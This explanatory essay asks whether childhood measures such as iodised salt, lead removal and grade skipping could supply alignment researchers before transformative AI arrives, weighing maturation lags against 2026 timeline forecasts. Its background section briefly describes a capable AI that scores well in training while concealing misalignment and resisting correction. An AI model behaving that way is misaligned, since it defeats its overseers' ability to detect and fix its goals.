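# Childhood cognitive interventions and the time left before transformative AI

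## Childhood interventions as help for AI alignment, and the objection from time

A childhood cognitive intervention changes a person's environment before birth or in childhood to try to raise their later cognitive ability. Examples include adding iodine to table salt and stripping lead paint from old houses. Governments and charities pay for such measures because they make children healthier and better off. Some people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) see another benefit, since abler people might be better at making advanced AI safe. The objection from time is that the children will still be growing up when that AI arrives.

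### AI alignment and the supply of able researchers

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. This is difficult partly because developers train modern models rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. In training, an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs score well on some measure. A model may score well without doing what the developers wanted, and nobody can yet interpret the numbers well enough to be sure. People can notice and correct this problem in a weak system, but a system more capable than its overseers might conceal it or resist correction. A bad enough failure would leave nobody able to try again.

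Much of the case for wanting abler researchers rests on that last possibility. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025) sets out one detailed version. HIA stands for human intelligence amplification, meaning any method of making people markedly more intelligent. The author, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, spent about a decade on alignment, much of it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Benson-Tilsen argues that engineers in most fields can build something, watch it fail and build it again, but whoever builds an AI that could take over the world gets one attempt. The understanding therefore has to come first, from theory and foresight, and that requires new ideas. Benson-Tilsen thinks humanity is "still bottlenecked on ideas", since no one knows how to align such an AI, or how to persuade nearly everyone to leave it unbuilt for a century. *New cause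 area* (TsviBT, 2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, argues that more money and more staff of the present kind would hardly help for now.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, hold a similar view. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes alignment as probably solvable in principle but far beyond today's researchers on the first critical try, and adds that "perhaps smarter humans would have a shot". Smarter humans might also be better at drafting treaties and professional rules that hold.

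This diagnosis is contested. Benson-Tilsen claims only that a significant part of the field agrees with it, and researchers who see alignment as difficult but ordinary engineering have less reason to wait for geniuses. Others may agree that the field lacks something but doubt that it lacks intelligence. If alignment research suffers mainly from poor philosophical judgement, or from clever people working on the wrong problems, raising intelligence would help only indirectly.

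### What the interventions change, and what IQ measures

Iodine is the clearest example of how a childhood intervention works. The body needs iodine to make thyroid hormone, which controls the growth of neural networks in the fetus. A shortage in the first three months of pregnancy permanently lowers the child's intelligence, even if the child takes supplements later in life. Salt producers can prevent the shortage by adding iodine to table salt, for a few cents per person per year. Lead poisons the developing brain, and children take it in from old paint, pipes and contaminated soil, so the intervention is to remove it. Better nutrition supplies the food and micronutrients that a growing brain needs, and early education provides teaching and stimulation. All of these interventions act on the environment while the brain is still developing, without changing the child's genes.

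Reprogenetics, by contrast, means selecting or editing the genes of future children. TsviBT uses the term for technology that lets parents make such choices. The simplest form is embryo selection, in which a laboratory reads the DNA of several embryos created through in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and the parents choose which to implant, partly based on a statistical prediction of some trait.

Researchers usually report the effects of these measures in IQ points. An IQ test is a set of tasks, such as defining words, completing patterns and holding numbers in memory. People who do well on one task tend to do well on the rest, and the IQ score summarises that common element. Test makers scale the scores so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of spread, is 15. Scores roughly follow a bell curve, so about one person in six scores above 115, one in 44 above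 130, and one in 740 above 145. The alignment argument is mostly about the upper tail, the people with very high scores.

An IQ score ranks a person against other people, so someone who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70. Across large groups, IQ predicts exam results and job performance fairly well, but it is a poor guide to what a particular person will achieve. The tests do not try to measure creativity, persistence or good judgement, and a score does not show whether someone will take an interest in AI. The psychologist Keith Stanovich has argued that rational thinking is distinct from IQ, so people with high scores can still reason badly about their own beliefs. Writers on AI risk often use "intelligence" to mean something wider than IQ. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) included creativity, social intuition and wisdom. An intervention that raises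 IQ by a few points may or may not improve those.

### How the idea entered the discussion of AI risk

Bostrom's short 2009 essay, which shares its title with a later book, already contained both halves of the idea. He called human brain power arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of human civilization" and listed ways to increase it: infant nutrition, reduced pollution, sleep and exercise, prevention of diseases that affect the brain, education, drugs, and genetic selection. He also warned that humanity's future might depend on whether designers make the first superintelligent machine friendly to people. But he did not connect the two by proposing, for example, infant nutrition as a route to safer AI. Waiting twenty years for children to grow up would not have looked like much of an obstacle at the time, since Bostrom wrote that human-level AI did not seem imminent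 and that no one could tell whether it would take a couple of decades or several centuries.

Also in 2009, Carl Shulman, later a research fellow at MIRI, described a more powerful form of selection. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Iterated embryo selection* describes how technicians would sequence embryos in the laboratory, select the best, derive eggs and sperm from their stem cells, combine these into new embryos, and repeat the cycle. Several generations of selection would fit into a fraction of the time one person takes to grow up, but the resulting child would still have to grow up at the normal speed.

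Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, presented genetic selection as a complement to environmental measures such as education and nutrition, and examined its feasibility, timescale and effects on society. They concluded that embryo selection alone might have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following 50 years, with larger effects building up over generations. Eggs and sperm derived from stem cells could make the changes very large. The paper treats human ability as an input to economic success and scientific progress in general.

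MIRI had drawn the connection to AI the year before, when the preprint came out. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) suggested that iterated embryo selection and running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer might be the only methods of raising intelligence strong enough to shift the odds of getting "Friendly AI" (an older name for roughly what is now called aligned AI) before the unfriendly kind. But MIRI could not say whether the odds would improve or worsen. A smarter humanity might be wiser about AI, but it might also build dangerous AI sooner, because many people can work on AI capabilities in parallel, while the work of making AI friendly is harder to divide.

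This doubt has persisted. Benson-Tilsen answers it with a reversal test, which asks whether making people less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI. If it would not, and if today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, then raising it probably helps. He concedes that this is no proof, and it does little to persuade anyone who shares MIRI's particular worry, because a person who thinks slower scientific progress gives alignment a better chance can answer yes. The objection from time is that even if abler people would make AI safer, they would not come soon enough.

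People have debated the timing mostly in connection with reprogenetics, and hardly at all in connection with iodine or lead. The same delay applies to both kinds of intervention, since a child born next year from a selected embryo will turn twenty in the same year as a child born next year to a mother with enough iodine. If anything, the environmental measures can begin sooner, because iodised salt is already on sale and iterated embryo selection does not exist.

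Childhood interventions are expected to help much less per child than reprogenetics. *SRG 4*, a set of reading-group notes from 2014 on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, says that nutrition and other current interventions offer modest gains, whereas genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. *If Anyone Builds It* uses the word "modest" even for people one or two steps beyond Einstein, and no one expects iodised salt to produce such people. So a defence of reprogenetics that accepts a small chance of being in time because the help would be enormous does not automatically work for childhood interventions. Reprogenetics also meets moral opposition that iodised salt and lead removal do not. Under Benson-Tilsen's 2026 post, one commenter objected to any discussion of the subject on the forum because of its association with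 eugenics, and another predicted that societies which adopted the technology would come to treat their neighbours as inferior.

### The objection stated

Within hours, Riccardo Zucco raised the objection under the same post, in a reply to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (TsviBT). Zucco called time the biggest logical hurdle, because a child born now with enhanced abilities "will not be an active researcher for at least 20–25 years". If artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, came within 15 years, Zucco argued, the new minds would miss the decisive period. Benson-Tilsen put the lag somewhat lower, at 15 to 20 years, but said of the point about the 15-year window, "This is largely true, yeah." He then argued that amplification could still do some good by showing that nobody has to gamble everything on AGI. A commenter on *We have to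 Upgrade*, a forum post in favour of linking human brains to computers, had already argued more briefly that genetic engineering would take decades to have an effect, and so matters only to someone betting that AI is a long way off.

Applied to childhood interventions and set out in full, the argument has four premises.

1. An intervention begun now yields no working researcher for two decades or more.
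2. Transformative AI will probably arrive before then.
3. Help that comes after that date is worth nothing for alignment.
4. Faster ways to add research capacity exist.

Therefore, funders should not pay for childhood interventions for the sake of alignment.

"Transformative AI" here means AI that could change civilisation as a whole, for instance by taking over if misaligned or by doubling the pace of science. Most of the people quoted above write "AGI" instead. The two thresholds overlap but aren't identical, so forecasts of AGI only approximate forecasts of transformative AI.

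A little notation shows how the premises fit together. Let *L* be the maturation lag, the time from the start of an intervention to the first useful research by the people it helped. Let *T* be the time until transformative AI arrives. Let *B* be the benefit to alignment if the researchers are ready first, and *b* the benefit if they are not. Then

expected benefit = P(*T* > *L*) × *B* + P(*T* ≤ *L*) × *b*

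where P stands for "the probability that". The first probability, P(*T* > *L*), is the chance of being in time. Premise 1 says that *L* is at least twenty years. Premise 2 puts the chance of being in time below one half. Premise 3 sets *b* to zero, which removes the second term altogether.

The discounted benefit is smaller than *B*, but it is not zero. The size of the discount depends on what probability "probably" stands for in premise 2, and forecasts of AI differ so widely that Forethought's *Broad Timelines* urges everyone to spread their estimate over a broad range of years. A donor with no better use for the money could reasonably pay for a one-in-five chance of a large benefit, so the argument needs premise 4. If there are quicker ways to add research capacity, such as moving trained people into alignment from other work, the discounted benefit has to exceed what the same money would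 achieve through them. Zucco made a similar comparison, arguing that direct work on alignment looked more tractable than raising cleverer people to do it. But Zucco did not accept the full conclusion, and would still have put some funds into human enhancement as a hedge.

The conclusion applies to only one reason for funding these measures. Severe iodine deficiency in pregnancy can cause cretinism (stunted growth and lasting intellectual disability), and lead harms children whether or not any of them would have become a researcher. Someone who accepts all four premises can still fund iodised salt to prevent such harm. TsviBT makes the same distinction for reprogenetics, considering it well worth having even if AI posed no danger.

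## The years from a healthier pregnancy to a working researcher

Premise 1 rests so far on two round figures for genetically enhanced children, Zucco's 20 to 25 years and Benson-Tilsen's 15 to 20. For a measure such as iodised salt, the maturation lag is the time needed to set up a programme, plus pregnancy, childhood and school, a university degree, research training, and the time a trained person then needs to produce something useful.

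### Setting up a programme, and pregnancy

The set-up time depends on what the programme has to change. Iodising salt is among the quickest public health measures, because a few producers can add iodine to something that everyone already buys. American producers began in 1924, and *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency* (Feyrer, Politi and Weil, 2017) says they converted the country's salt in a very short period. Other countries have iodised their salt too, and the charity evaluator GiveWell, cited by Giving What We Can, found a reasonably strong case that countrywide iodisation reduces deficiency. Lead takes longer, because somebody has to find and remove old paint and pipes house by house.

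The speed of the American change caused harm. Feyrer and colleagues document a large rise in thyroid-related deaths afterwards, mostly among older people in places where iodine deficiency had been common. A government that phased iodine in to avoid these deaths would reach some mothers later.

The blogger Beren allows 15 to 30 years for the laboratory methods behind the more ambitious forms of reprogenetics to be ready for wide use, and then adds the years the children need to grow up.

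Pregnancy adds nine months. If iodised salt reaches a deficient region in the spring of 2027, the first children protected from conception will be born in early 2028.

### University and research training

Those children turn 18 in 2046. If they go straight to university and take a four-year degree, they graduate at 22, in 2050. The best record of the next step, usually a doctorate, is the US Survey of Earned Doctorates, which counts the people who receive research doctorates from American universities each year. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Median age and age distribution of research doctorate recipients* puts the median age in 2024 at 31.4 across all fields, 30.8 in computer and information sciences, and 29.3 in mathematics and statistics. Only 1.5% of recipients in each of those two fields were 25 or younger. In computer and information sciences, half were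 between 26 and 30, and about one in six was over 35.

The doctoral programme accounts for only part of this time. In a companion table from the same survey, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Science and engineering research doctorate recipients*, computer scientists took a median of 5.7 years to earn the doctorate after starting the programme, but 8.3 years after their bachelor's degree. Master's degrees account for some of the difference, and jobs and changes of subject presumably do too. Only 38% of the new computer science doctors had a bachelor's degree in the same broad field, compared with 81% in mathematics, where it took 7.0 years to get from bachelor's degree to doctorate.

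These are American degrees, and many of the children with the most to gain from iodine live elsewhere. That may not matter much, because a third of the doctorates went to people on temporary visas, whose median age was 31.2, compared with 31.6 for citizens and permanent residents.

However, many people start alignment research without a doctorate. MATS, a programme in Berkeley and London, pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced researchers. Ryan Kidd, who helps to run it, said on *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the median fellow is 27, about 15% already have a doctorate, and 20% have no bachelor's degree. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* describes 12 weeks of mentored research, after which about three-quarters of the fellows stay for another 6 to 12 months. A typical fellow who takes the extension therefore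 finishes at about 28, two or three years younger than the typical new computer science PhD. Children born in 2028 would reach that age in 2056.

Kidd's figures show who gets in, which is a lower bar than doing valuable work. Kidd reports that fellows who arrive with research experience do much better on average, and organisations with money to spend find it very hard to hire people who can soon lead projects. Kidd thinks staying in academia and finishing the PhD is a strong option for many people.

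The case for raising intelligence depends mostly on exceptional researchers, so the ages of exceptional scientists may be a better guide than those of ordinary graduates. In *Age and Great Invention*, Jones (2008) collected the ages at which Nobel laureates did their prize-winning research and at which inventors made the great technological advances of the twentieth century. Of these achievements, 42% came in the person's thirties, 30% in their forties and 14% after 50. Only 7% of the sample had produced one by 26, and nobody had before 19.

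Raw ages can mislead, because a population with more fifty-year-olds in it will produce more fifty-year-old inventors even if nothing about invention has changed. Jones corrected for this with a model in which the average innovative potential of people aged *a* is

*x*(*a*) = *L*₁(*a*) × *L*₂(*a*)

Here *L*₁ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and gives the share of people who have finished their training by age *a*. *L*₂ is a second curve that falls slowly in later life. The chance that a given advance came from someone aged *a* is proportional to *x*(*a*) multiplied by the number of people of that age, which Jones took from US census data. Fitting the model to American innovators, Jones estimated that the average age at which they became active rose from about 23 in 1900 to about 31 in 2000, and that the age of peak potential rose from around 30 to nearly 40. Productivity in middle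 age and beyond hardly changed, so innovators did not make up for the later start. Jones argues that they start later because each generation has more to learn before it can add anything.

If that trend continues, people born in 2028 will start later than 31. Alignment could be an exception. People can enter it at 27, probably partly because it is a young field with a short reading list, but by the 2050s it will have had another thirty years to accumulate things to learn. Kidd expects AI tools to lower the minimum technical skill that a newcomer needs, which would have the opposite effect. It is hard to guess which effect will be larger.

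### The calendar for three groups of children

The table applies these ages to children born in 2028 and to children who are 10 or 15 in 2027, assuming that today's ages will still hold.

| | Born in 2028 | Aged 10 in 2027 | Aged 15 in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 18 | 2046 | 2035 | 2030 |
| Turn 22, with a first degree | 2050 | 2039 | 2034 |
| Turn 27, the median age of MATS fellows | 2055 | 2044 | 2039 |
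| Median doctorate, from mathematics to computer science | 2057–59 | 2046–48 | 2041–43 |
| Turn 40, near the peak that Jones estimated | 2068 | 2057 | 2052 |

Premise 1 looks generous for the youngest group. Counting from 2027, they will take 28 years to reach the age of a typical MATS fellow and 30 to 32 years to reach the age at which people typically earn a doctorate. These figures cover only the first year's births. If the 2024 pattern of ages holds, those children will have earned about half of the computer science doctorates they will ever earn by 2058, when they are 30. Children born five years later will then be 25, and almost none will have finished a doctorate. A programme that starts in 2027 would reach its full yearly effect on the supply of researchers some time in the 2060s.

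For children who are already 15, premise 1 is false as stated, since they will be 27 in 12 years, but little can be done for them by that age. They are too old for early education. Iodine also comes too late, since Giving What We Can points out that the studies that found large benefits from iodised salt in the United States and Switzerland concern exposure before birth. Removing lead from a ten-year-old's home prevents further exposure, but it does not reliably undo the harm from lead the child swallowed as a toddler. Better food helps a malnourished child at any age, although the brain grows fastest before birth and in the first two years.

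That leaves ordinary schooling, which still raises test scores in the teens. A funder can also find able fifteen-year-olds and teach them about AI, but this changes what they work on and does little to raise their ability. So the table's two columns for older ages mostly describe a schools programme or a talent search. The measures that prompted the idea, especially iodine, belong in the first column.

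### How far faster schooling can shorten the wait

Some of the lag is due to custom, since schools move children up one year at a time, including most of those who could go faster. The best evidence on what happens when children do go faster comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which from 1972 to 1983 recruited American children who had taken the SAT, a university entrance test, by age 13, and followed them for decades. Among those with mathematics scores in the top 1% for their age, *When Less Is More* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2012) compared 363 who later skipped at least one school grade with 657 who did not. It matched the two groups exactly on sex and earlier grade skipping, and approximately on test scores, interests and family background.

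Among those who earned a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, the skippers finished 1.6 years younger at the median and published their first scientific papers at about 25. In the group recruited in 1972–74, the skippers first published at 25.2 and the others at 28. The gap was 1.7 years in the next group and 0.3 in the last. The last group had by far the highest bar for entry, a score in the top 0.01% for age, and its members first published soon after 25 whether or not they had skipped. Other forms of acceleration had become more common by then, which may partly explain why the gap shrank. It is also possible that very able people in the American system publish their first paper at around 25, and that skipping a grade does little to change this.

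Most skippers had skipped only one grade, so the study cannot show the effect of skipping four or five. It does suggest that acceleration might produce more researchers as well as produce them sooner, because 16.3% of the skippers earned a scientific doctorate, compared with 7.9% of the others. Ambition could explain much of that gap. Park and colleagues calculated how strong an unmeasured difference between the groups would have to be to explain their statistically significant results. For some outcomes, a trait that raised the odds of skipping by little more than a tenth would be enough.

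Accelerating a child's education does not seem to do lasting harm. Susan Pinker's *The (Gifted) Kids Are All Right* describes a follow-up at age 50 that found no relationship between acceleration and psychological balance.

With a determined school system, a child born in early 2028 could skip a grade, leave school at 17 in 2045, take a three-year degree, spend a year in something like MATS, and start work in 2049 at the age of 21. That is still 22 years after the programme began. Without university, the child could enter MATS at 18, the minimum age on MATS's *Summer 2025* page, and be working in 2047.

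A few people do go that fast. The youngest MATS fellow was 18. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Kidd, mentioned Neel Nanda and Chris Olah, two leading researchers on interpreting the inner workings of AI models, as people who broke into the field very young and partly defined it. Kidd called them prodigies and said the programme's main job with fellows of that class is to get out of their way. But MATS accepts only 4% or 5% of its applicants, and few of those it accepts are as young as 18. A childhood intervention affects everyone born in a region in a given year, and most of the future researchers among them will take the usual route at about the usual speed.

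In Jones's sample of people who made a great advance, 93% had not yet made it at 26. This is evidence against the idea that the rarest minds mature earliest, and that the few who matter most would therefore be ready by 2047. Beren also concludes from the history that most geniuses, including prodigies, began their major contributions in their twenties. Beren thinks strong genetic enhancement might speed this up, but probably by no more than a few years. Benson-Tilsen's lower figure of 15 years would require researchers who are 15 years old.

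### What happened after 1924

Salt iodisation in the United States is an earlier example of this delay. The first children conceived after iodised salt went on sale were born around 1925 and turned 18 around 1943, when many of them joined the armed forces. Feyrer and colleagues used military records from the two world wars to compare people born before and after iodisation, in places naturally rich and naturally poor in iodine. The earliest evidence of the effect in adults therefore dates from the first half of the 1940s, up to about 20 years after iodised salt went on sale.

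Scientific careers took longer to start. In Jones's trend, the starting age rose from 23 in 1900 to 31 in 2000, which puts it at about 27 in the early 1950s. A future great scientist born in 1925 would therefore have become active around 1952, some 28 years after iodisation began. The true date may be later, because Jones also found that people whose training was interrupted by a world war had to make up the lost time afterwards, and this group reached university age during the Second World War. For a programme beginning in 2027, the same calculation with a starting age of 31 gives 2059, a lag of 32 years.

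It took much longer for anyone to measure the salt's effect. *The Economic Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency* (Feyrer, Politi and Weil, 2009), a preliminary version of the study, appeared 85 years after iodisation began, and the published paper followed eight years later. The wartime records that contained the effect, about one standard deviation of IQ in the most deficient quarter of the population, were by then more than six decades old. A modern programme could have results far sooner, because psychologists could test its first children when they start school, around 2034. Those tests would show whether the children score higher, but nobody could begin to check whether any of them does better research until about 2050.

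## When transformative AI is forecast to arrive

The children helped by an iodine programme that starts in 2027 could begin alignment research in about 2047 if they skipped university, and around 2055 or later if they took the usual route. Premise 2 is that transformative AI will probably have arrived by then. Most forecasts published in 2026 support this premise, several by a wide margin. But even a modest chance of late arrival can matter to a funder, who can't learn much about that chance from the most likely year or the median, the numbers people usually quote.

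### What each forecast dates

Forecasters predict dates for different events. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses a series of milestones. The lowest is the Automated Coder. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. Top-expert AI is at least as good as the top human experts at almost all cognitive tasks.

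Years could separate these milestones from each other and from any change in the wider world. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander expects superhuman AI to exist before human-level AI has finished spreading through the world. If he is right, a date for top-expert AI is close to a date for AI that could take over, but possibly well before AI has transformed the economy.

The objection from time depends mostly on when AI will be able to take over, because new alignment researchers can contribute little once a misaligned system has that ability. Forecasts of automated coding therefore give too early a date for premise 2, while forecasts of cheap, widespread AI may give one that is too late.

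### The forecasts of 2026

In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of anyone at the AI Futures Project, moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives their medians as of August: November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2030 for Lifland and January 2029 for Brendan Halstead. All three forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown by them or by governments.

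One of the methods behind the August figures is simple enough to follow by hand. It starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. So uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19:

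log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

which gives May 2028. If the doubling time were twice as long, the date would move only to early 2030. To push it past 2050, the doubling time would have to be nearly six years. A model of this kind can hardly produce a late date unless the trend itself breaks, so a forecaster who leaves a sizeable chance for late arrival is mostly expressing doubt about the model. Halstead did this openly. The group's full model gave nearly 90% for an Automated Coder by January 2035, which Halstead thought too confident and cut to 80%.

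The group's newest forecast is much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance of top-expert AI before 2028, again assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They changed their forecast mainly because METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is now progressing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI helps with the research. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's modelled forecast had given such an acceleration less than a 4% chance by November. The surprise is a good reason to revise the forecast, but it also casts some doubt on the model. Lifland and colleagues wrote the update quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the conclusion.

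During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Nikola Jurkovic all moved their AGI dates later, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026). Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved theirs earlier again in 2026. The AI Futures Project has said in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that it cannot confidently predict a specific year.

The founders of Google DeepMind also expect AGI soon. Demis Hassabis told interviewers in October 2026 that it was two to three years away, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*. Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, as Digg reported on 25 November. Legg means AI that can do roughly the cognitive tasks a typical person can, which is a lower bar than the full human range Hassabis means. Both have an interest in AI looking imminent,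 but company leaders' forecasts have been more accurate than that might suggest. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that what the leaders expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Even if Hassabis's three years also took three times as long, AGI would arrive in 2035.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Ege Erdil, a researcher long associated with later dates, gave a median of 2040 for full automation in a debate that Patel published on 27 November, and about a 20% chance of an intelligence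 explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. In March, *Broad Timelines* had quoted Erdil's median for full automation of remote work as 2045. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for AGI was February 2033 on 4 September, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives much later dates. The institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) in April and May. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such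 a system exists. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. The cost limit and the wait for a panel to agree both make these dates later than the first appearance of an equally able system.

In *Broad Timelines*, written for Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median forecast of 2038 for transformative AI. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, with a 10% chance of an earlier arrival and a 10% chance of a later one.

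### The chance left after 2050

Kokotajlo's and Halstead's August median forecasts for the arrival of an Automated Coder were only 14 months apart. Their 90th percentiles, the dates by which each was 90% sure it would have arrived, were April 2030 and January 2050. Lifland's was October 2070. The three forecasters differ a great deal on whether children born in 2028 might grow up before an Automated Coder arrives, even though their medians roughly agree.

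Kokotajlo's forecast for top-expert AI, as Ord described it in March, had a long tail. The probability peaked in 2028, but only 27% of it lay at or before the peak. The median was 2030, and the 90th percentile fell some time after 2050. Ord divided the forecast by American presidential terms and found 28% of the probability in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later.

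The table gives each forecast's probability that transformative AI will arrive after 2050. Where a forecaster published only a few points on the probability curve, the figure is an interpolation.

| Forecast | Milestone | Median | Chance after 2050 | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, March 2026, in Forethought | Top-expert AI | 2030 | At least 10% | Ord's reading of Kokotajlo's curve |
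| Kokotajlo, August 2026, in Lifland and colleagues | Automated Coder | November 2027 | Under 10% | Stated 90th percentile, April 2030 |
| Halstead, August 2026, in Lifland and colleagues | Automated Coder | January 2029 | Just under 10% | Stated 90th percentile, January 2050 |
| Lifland, August 2026, in Lifland and colleagues | Automated Coder | January 2030 | About 16% | Interpolated; 10% after October 2070 is stated |
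| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | Under 50% | Follows from the median |
| Ord, March 2026, in Forethought | Transformative AI | 2038 | About 33% | Interpolated between stated points |
| Expert panel, spring 2026, Forecasting Research Institute | AGI at limited cost | 2050, if this century | About 60% | Calculated from stated figures |

Hassabis, Legg and Patel gave no figure for late arrival, and the headline numbers in the November update by Lifland and colleagues cover only the next two years.

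The panel's 60% combines the 20% chance that AGI does not come this century with half of the remaining 80%. It is approximate, since the median answers to two questions need not belong to the same person. Ord's figure takes a little more work. In March 2026 the median was 12 years away, the 90th percentile 100 years away, and the end of 2050 about 25 years away. Suppose that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve above the median. The 90th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.28 standard deviations above its middle, so the end of 2050 lies

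1.28 × ln(25/12) / ln(100/12) ≈ 0.44

standard deviations above it, and about 33% of the probability lies further out. The same method, applied below the median, gives a 21% chance of arrival within five years. Ord's own figure is about one in five, so the assumed shape seems to be close. Lifland's 16% comes from the same calculation.

Using 2050 as the cut-off slightly favours the interventions, since few of the children would be doing research by then. If the cut-off moves to the end of 2055, the chance that transformative AI has not yet arrived falls to about 53% on the panel's forecast. On Ord's it falls only to about 29%, because his forecast is spread over a century and five years make little difference. Premise 2 is therefore about as likely to be true as false on the panel's figures. On Ord's it is true, but the children still have a better than one-in-four chance of being in time.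 On the AI Futures Project's figures, that chance is perhaps one in ten.

The August rows understate the tail for two reasons. Transformative AI comes after automated coding, possibly long after if the later steps prove hard. The forecasts also assume progress at full speed, so they exclude delays from war, regulation or any agreement to slow down. The November evidence suggests a smaller tail, but none of the table's tail figures for top-expert or transformative AI reflects it, except possibly Erdil's.

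### Whether disagreement should widen the forecast

Ord argues that nearly everyone should hold a broad distribution over arrival dates, for two reasons. First, well-informed people disagree. A person who settles on a narrow range of years has to assume that peers who disagree are almost certainly wrong, although such peers turn out to have the more accurate view about half the time. Many of them also come from other fields and know things that no single forecaster is well placed to judge. Second, the experts' own distributions are broad, as Kokotajlo's was, even when the public remembers only a year. Ord suggests averaging the curves of several experts who disagree as a reasonable start.

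The slower forecasters' record is an argument for giving them less weight. Todd found that almost everyone underestimated AI over those 18 months and that the superforecasters were furthest off. Todd, who also sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That forecast was more optimistic than most, but the best AI had reached 94% by September. The panel's experts made a similar error in their spring survey. They expected that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. METR reported a model at 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

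This record should lower the weight on the panel's date of 2050, but perhaps by less than it seems. Todd says those early personal forecasts were too slow partly because of doubt that the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, and partly because of misjudging how quickly test scores climb once they start to rise. If other forecasters made the same mistakes, their many misses come from only one or two errors. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there have been none. These effects are closer to transformation than test scores are, so forecasters who underestimated test scores could still be right that the world changes slowly.

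The combined chance that transformative AI arrives after 2050 depends heavily on how much weight each view gets. Suppose a fast view gives a 5% chance of arrival after 2050 and a slow view, like the panel's, gives 60%. Weighting them equally gives about 33%, close to Ord's figure, and weighting the fast view four times as heavily gives 16%. Getting below 10% requires putting more than 90% of the weight on the fast view. Moving the fast view's median from 2028 to 2032 would barely change the chance of arrival after 2050.

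### New concepts and the mathematics of 2026

The weight the slow view deserves depends partly on whether today's AI lacks something essential. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (TsviBT, 2023), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that it does, and puts the median for AGI at about 2075, with a 3–10% chance in the first 10 to 15 years and another 40–45% over the following 45. If the probability is spread evenly within each period, roughly 80% falls after 2050. Benson-Tilsen called the original estimates little better than guesses, and the argument behind them matters more than the numbers.

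Benson-Tilsen argues that people will first build AGI by combining a set of significant ideas about intelligence, some of which are probably still missing. Finding them takes deep and original thinkers, and many of the insights have to come one after another, so adding people or computers speeds up progress only a little. On this account, large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, have not supplied the missing ideas. Their concepts are fixed and partial, and come mostly from the human writing they train on. A person can rework an old concept to fit a new situation, whereas a language model can only recombine the concepts it has. Impressive answers are weak evidence of understanding, because developers optimise models for tasks that are short, easy to score and well covered by examples.

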